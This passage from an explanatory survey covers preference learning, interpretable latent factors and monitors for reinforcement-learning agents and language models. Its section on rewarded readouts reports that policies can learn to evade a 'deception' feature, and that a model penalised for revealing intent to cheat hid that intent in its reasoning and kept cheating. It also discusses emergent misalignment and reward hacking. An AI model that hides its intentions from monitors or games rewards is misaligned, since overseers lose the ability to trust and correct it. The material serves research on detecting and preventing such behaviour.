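If every answer in the training data has the same score on both factors, r always equals that score, so a model with the weights reversed would predict every choice in that data equally well. But if one new answer has scores of 4 and 1 and another has scores of 1 and 4, their true rewards are 1.75 and 3.25. People prefer the second answer, while the reversed model predicts that they prefer the first.

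Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use the theory of causal inference to set out conditions under which preferences do reveal the effects of factors:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
- No confounding: people's tastes do not affect which pairs they judge.
- Sufficiency: the factors include everything about the request and answers that affects the reward.
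- Positivity: every combination of factor values has some chance of appearing.

If all four conditions hold, the average preference for a new pair equals the average for observed pairs with the same factor values. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and other data can sometimes make up for one that doesn't hold.

In practice, factors don't have to coincide perfectly to cause trouble. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from the formula above and varied the correlation between the two factors in the training data. They tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative:

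| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly notice the problem. The full dataset the researchers drew their examples from has a correlation of 0.63, so even moderately correlated factors are a realistic concern.

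If the Half-Cheetah always lowers its body when it spreads its legs, comparisons of its ordinary runs can't show which of the two people like. Latent interventions could help, because a developer who can set the factors separately can ask people to compare a wide, high stance with a narrow, low one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of deliberate variation for language models. But it works only if the factors are separate, because a factor that changes both leg spread and body height would reproduce the problem.

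Setting factors does not remove confounding. For example, medical experts may ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers, so a reward model could wrongly learn that everyone who asks a technical question wants a technical answer. In a second experiment, one simulated group judged answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When each group had judged only its own kind of request, all three types of reward model predicted less than 55% of choices correctly after the groups swapped requests. Assigning requests at random would break the link between group and type of request.

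Neither experiment compared feedback on factors with feedback alone. Both measured how well reward models predicted choices, not how a policy trained on those models would behave. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people to explain their preferences, which could reveal differences in their goals.

### Adding reasons to preferences

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feedback is more useful when people give reasons for it. The agent drives a car around a simulated racetrack. The researchers used 600 recorded drives to train a world model, a network that predicts what the driver would see after each action. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and judged pairs of short clips from that session.

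For each pair, the person first says whether each clip is safe, meaning that the car avoids the grass. They choose a favourite only if both clips are safe. The label μ for the first clip is then

- 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0 if only the second is;
- 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.25 if they prefer the second;
- 0.5 if both are unsafe or the person has no preference.

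The reward model trains on these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a single pair, that loss is lowest when the clips' total rewards differ by

R₁ − R₂ = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

With a label of 0.75, the safe clip's reward is 1.1 higher than the unsafe clip's. With a label of 1, the difference has no limit, so training keeps increasing it. Ordinary preference feedback uses a label of 1 for every clear preference, whether the worse clip was dangerous or merely slow.

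Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that reasons make the reward model prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels have a stronger influence while the model's predictions are uncertain. This supports the idea but does not guarantee a safe driver, because the outcome also depends on the clips, the network and the accuracy of the world model.

The researchers compared this method directly with preferences alone:

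| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Total time for 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 7.09 | About 59 minutes |
| Preferences, with ties allowed | 7.36 | About 62 minutes |
| Preferences with reasons | 7.88 | About 66 minutes |

With reasons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with either kind of plain preference. It also scored significantly lower on the game's performance measure than with preferences that allowed ties, mainly because it slowed down for bends. Which method is better therefore depends on how much time on the grass matters relative to the performance score. People spent nearly the same amount of time on each method, so extra effort explains little of the difference.

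The statistical tests cover ten drives with the best model from each method. One person gave most of the feedback. A second person repeated the labelling with reasons, and the car trained on those labels stayed off the grass in all its test drives. The two people disagreed on about 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, but on 23% of the others.

Mistakes about safety did much more damage than other mistakes. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons got only a little worse, while the cars trained without reasons got much worse. Once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, training with reasons lost its advantage.

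A reason works like a named factor in the person's judgement, and the developer can adjust its weight without collecting new answers. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, people named the most serious problem in each pair. Lowering the label for pothole cases from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Even a change from 1 to 0.98 had visible effects. Such a small change can matter because a label of 0.98 fits best when the rewards differ by 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit on the difference.

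These weights did not always act separately. Reducing the weight of collisions with other cars also made the car hit slightly more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one. A developer would not have expected this from the names of the weights alone.

The experiment changed how an agent drove without changing a policy network. At regular intervals, the agent simulated many action sequences in the world model and carried out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward. The results therefore support using reasons to train a reward model, but they don't show how well a policy trained on that reward would drive.

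The reward model also may not learn the property that people give as their reason. Everyone labelled driving on grass as unsafe, but the grass was green in every training clip. When the researchers changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, the car still drove competitively. When they changed both, it did much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to favour grey and avoid green.

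## Using latent factors to check and correct what feedback taught

Training changes a policy without showing people what the policy has learned. If people can interpret some of its latent factors, they can examine those factors after training, test whether the policy relies on something it shouldn't, and correct it in the next round of training.

### A Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari games around concept bottlenecks, which pass on only named quantities. Their agents, called SCoBots, turn a screen into an action in three stages:

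1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. In *Pong*, the objects are the ball, the two paddles and the two scores.
2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these quantities. An algorithm then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, and the tree plays the game.

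Each test in the tree compares a named quantity with a threshold. In an example from Delfosse and colleagues, one test checks whether the vertical distance between the opponent's paddle and the player's is greater than 24. People can follow these tests from the top of the tree to the action.

When the researchers did this for *Pong*, they found that the agent moved its paddle based on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game's programmed opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent were 99.6% correlated. The agent's reward was correct, so this was another case of goal misgeneralisation.

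Ordinary agents that learned from images had the same fault, but it was harder to see. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, marked the ball and both paddles. The maps would look much the same for an agent that tracked the ball and watched its opponent to aim its shots.

To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. They also trained new agents without the opponent in their list of objects.

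| Agent | Average score in ordinary *Pong* | With an invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from images | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with the opponent listed | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The highest possible score is 21, and random play averages −20.7. The ordinary scores are too similar to reveal the fault. The agent in the last row succeeds against an invisible opponent, as expected, because it never receives the opponent's position. The more informative result is that it scored no worse in ordinary play, despite no longer being able to use that position to aim. The new agents also lacked several other quantities, such as colour and speed, so the 0.3-point difference does not measure the effect of removing the opponent alone.

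*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported signs of this fault, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Its *Pong* agents often won 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random against a human or an opponent that tracked it only some of the time. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Testing against different opponents was therefore enough to raise the suspicion, and the readable tree showed which quantity to remove.

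Removing a quantity does not help if the reward itself is wrong. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The researchers used the named quantities to add a reward for progress towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level every time.

The evidence has two important limits. The researchers inspected and corrected the agents themselves, so it is unclear how well other people could. They also took the objects from the game's memory rather than recognising them on the screen. In a test with simulated recognition errors, agents that used a neural network instead of the tree did noticeably worse only in *Kangaroo*.

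### How removed information can return

Deleting one relation may not be enough, because an agent can often reconstruct it from others. Suppose someone forbids a *Pong* agent to use the vertical distance between the paddles but leaves each paddle's signed distance to the ball. Subtracting one from the other restores the forbidden quantity:

(opponent − ball) − (player − ball) = opponent − player

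If the opponent is at height 120, the ball at 118 and the player at 100, the two permitted distances are 2 and −18. Their difference is 20, which is the vertical distance between the opponent and the player. Removing the opponent from the list of objects prevents this calculation because it removes every relation that involves the opponent.

A neural network can learn such a subtraction easily, while a decision tree needs many separate tests to approximate it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the relations and left only the objects' properties, performance fell significantly in one of nine games for agents with a neural network and in six for agents with a tree.

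Some designs also include a residual link, which carries extra information around the bottleneck. If the link carries unnamed activations, people can no longer tell what the agent uses. A link that carries only named properties is easier to inspect, but it can still restore a relation someone deleted.

A permitted quantity can also carry extra information. Suppose a factor called "ball is high" should be either 0 or 1, but reward trains the network that computes it. When the ball is high, the network might output 0.91 if the opponent is high and 0.93 if the opponent is low, and later layers could respond to the difference. SCoBots avoid this problem because reward does not train their object extractor or change the formulas for their relations. In other designs, rounding the factor to 0 or 1 would remove the extra information.

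Even without leaks, an agent with a bottleneck can still learn the wrong thing from the quantities it is allowed to use. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. SCoBots' scores fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any type of agent. Colour changes hardly affected agents that received lists of objects, but many gameplay changes still caused large drops.

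People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of 15 modified versions. The researchers picked these versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so agents fail less often after a typical change than on these versions. The results still show that agents with named inputs learn shortcuts, although the names make those shortcuts easier to find.

### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

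Language models provide the strongest evidence that a readable factor can explain what training taught a large network. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning, then steered with these features to see which affected behaviour. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature.

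Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced them. The feature therefore met both conditions for a readable factor. It was also active in models trained on other kinds of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice.

The feature could also give an early warning. In some mixtures of correct and incorrect training examples, it became more active when only 5% were incorrect, a level at which behavioural tests did not yet find misalignment.

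This result is more encouraging than those of the auditing experiments in which sparse autoencoders helped little. The OpenAI researchers had an easier task because they could compare the same model before and after training and already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They also needed full access to the activations, a large dictionary of features and many steering trials.

Correcting the model took less work than explaining it. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour and did not require knowing about the feature.

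Only some of the study's experiments used reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded o3-mini for giving bad answers, and it also became misaligned more broadly. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a different persona. But the researchers compared features in versions of GPT-4o that had learned by imitating written examples, so the evidence that the same mechanism operates in reinforcement learning is indirect.

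### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

If people know which direction in the activations carries an unwanted concept, they can remove it while the model trains. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). For a direction d of length 1, the program replaces the activations h with

new h = h − (h · d) × d

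If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the new activations are (0, 4). Training then has to improve the model's answers without using the first number. After training, the program stops removing the direction. By contrast, the corrected *Pong* agents did not receive the opponent's position during training or afterwards.

In tests with insecure code, the researchers found candidate directions by comparing models before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They looked at texts that strongly activated each direction and selected the directions that seemed related to misalignment. Removing these directions during a new fine-tuning run reduced harmful answers about tenfold, and the researchers report no loss of performance on the training task.

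They also used two multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue pointed to the correct answer throughout training. As in the mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, no training example showed which cue the model should use. Removing the unwanted concept supplied that information without new examples.

This can be useful when nobody can produce examples that separate the two cues. But the insecure-code version needs an extra training run to find the directions, and people have to interpret them. If the selection misses a direction, or the network can represent the same concept elsewhere, the unwanted lesson may remain.

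All three tests used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Reinforcement learning may be harder because the policy generates its own training data. Removing a concept can change how the policy acts and therefore which situations it encounters, so a direction that people selected at the start may no longer be the right one to remove.

### Tracing a robot's behaviour to its training data

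A readable factor can also help people find the training data that produced a behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does this for vision-language-action policies with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents each feature with a single number, which suits a property that is present to some degree. But the position of a robot's gripper needs three coordinates, so an ordinary autoencoder tends to spread it over many features that each cover a small region.

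The new method gives each feature a block of several numbers and switches the whole block on or off together. The block's length represents how strongly the feature is present, and the proportions between the numbers represent the feature's value. For example, if the feature is a position, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) would represent different positions with equal strength, because both have a length of 5.

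The researchers trained both kinds of feature on about 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes. To test whether the features affected behaviour, they told a policy to pick up one of two objects and edited features to redirect it to the other. In the part of the network that represents the object's name, this took about 2.2 block features or 3.5 ordinary ones, with similar effects. But each block feature contained three numbers, so the block edits changed more numbers in total.

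They then used a feature for failure recovery, the robot's behaviour after something goes wrong, to search the policy's training data. They identified less than 1.4% of the training tokens (small pieces of the recorded data) as especially responsible for this behaviour, and masking those tokens was enough to remove it.

Most people would want a robot to keep the behaviour that was removed. The experiment shows that a feature can locate influential data, but improving a policy would require finding data that causes unwanted behaviour and removing it without losing anything useful. The result also comes from only one behaviour, in a policy that learned from demonstrations instead of rewards.

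For a policy trained on human feedback, a similar search might find the comparisons that led to a bad habit. People could then check only the answers to those comparisons for mistakes. If the answers were correct but didn't distinguish between two goals, removing them would not help.

### Detecting failures while a robot runs

Readable factors can also reveal problems that appear only after training. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used such factors to monitor robot policies as they ran. Their method labels sparse-autoencoder features with concepts from a fixed list. Some concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next".

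A feature keeps its name only if the name still fits on recordings that were not used to choose it. In particular, the concept must be true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how much it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. It combines these measurements z into a failure score:

score − usual score = Σ wⱼ × (zⱼ − usual zⱼ)

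The weights w come from recordings of successful and failed attempts, and "usual" means the average in successful ones. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and its recent activity is 0.9 instead of the usual 0.1, it adds 1.6 to the score. Because the score is a sum, the monitor can list the concepts that contributed most to an alarm. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy may be about to close the gripper too early.

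Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one that used all the activations. The table gives the probability that a failed attempt receives a higher failure score than a successful one (0.5 is chance), and then the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
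| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

In these simulations, restricting the monitor to named features barely reduced its performance. On the physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the operator stopping each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left few frames that showed the failure. The best of several versions they had specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, with one false alarm.

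The monitor was much better at detecting failures than at identifying their type. A language model turned each alarm into a short explanation, which gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The concepts did not cover every stage of the tasks, so the monitor could not distinguish some types of failure.

A feature's name may be reliable for monitoring but still mislead someone who uses the feature for steering. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature to a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. But in π0.5, forcing on a feature that predicted movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Strengthening this feature to correct the robot would have made the error worse.

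### When the readout is rewarded

Including a readout of unwanted behaviour in the reward can train a policy to evade the readout instead of behaving better. For example, if people penalise a policy whenever a "deception" feature is active, it may learn to deceive just as much in a way that no longer activates the feature.

Suppose the unwanted behaviour earns a reward of 10 and the intended behaviour earns 7. A penalty of 5 for activating the feature reduces the unwanted behaviour's reward to 5, so training should favour the intended one. But if the policy can represent the unwanted behaviour without activating the feature, and doing so reduces its reward by 1, that behaviour earns 9 and training should favour it again. The feature is now inactive, so people who rely on it will think they have solved the problem.

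Training strengthens whatever earns more reward. If a penalty depends on a readout of a latent factor, training may change how the policy represents that factor before it changes the behaviour, even if the policy has no intention to hide anything. Once the readout has stopped working, a larger penalty doesn't help because the policy no longer incurs it.

Written reasoning, though not a latent factor, raises the same problem. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to penalise a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often continued to cheat.

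In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides models' written reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This prevents the graders from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look good. However, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers may still change how the model reasons.

Rewarding an accurate readout can also produce the wrong behaviour. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an agent in the game *Skiing* according to its horizontal distances to the next pair of flags, it learned to stop between them. The distances remained correct but no longer indicated progress down the slope, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

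Using a readout to decide which policies to keep can weaken it, even if it is not part of the reward. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a bad policy, and the readout catches 90% of these without rejecting any good ones. Among the policies that pass, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%, are bad. This is a big improvement over 20%, but the readout cannot detect any of the bad policies that remain, so using it again will not find them.

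The methods that remove concepts or training data put weaker pressure on the readout. They don't reward the policy for keeping a feature inactive, but training can still lead it to represent the same information elsewhere, especially if people repeat the process many times. It is therefore sensible to keep at least one test that isn't used for training or for choosing between policies.

### What to recheck after training

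Training can change what a factor represents, what it affects, or both. After each round, a person who relies on readable factors should repeat the following checks:

- **Behaviour when cues come apart.** Test the policy where the intended cue and a suspected substitute disagree, as with the invisible *Pong* opponent. Include some new situations, because training may have taught the policy to pass the old tests.
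- **The factor's name.** Label new recordings and check how often the named property is present when the factor is active, and how often the factor misses it.
- **The effect of changing it.** Raise and lower the factor while the policy runs, and compare the results with random changes of the same size. The direction of the effect matters as well as its strength, as π0.5 shows.
- **Information that should be gone.** Train a new classifier to predict the removed concept from the current activations. If it succeeds, the information is still there, and further interventions can show whether the policy uses it.
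- **Alarm thresholds.** Measure missed failures and false alarms again, since a threshold that suited the old policy may not suit the new one.

Fitting a new sparse autoencoder after the latest training can help find features that the training created, but some differences from the old autoencoder will be accidental. Ahmed and colleagues found that two autoencoders fitted to the same OpenVLA policy from different random starts shared only 81% to 83% of their named features. If a fifth of the names change after training, fitting a second autoencoder to the old policy would show how many might have changed anyway.
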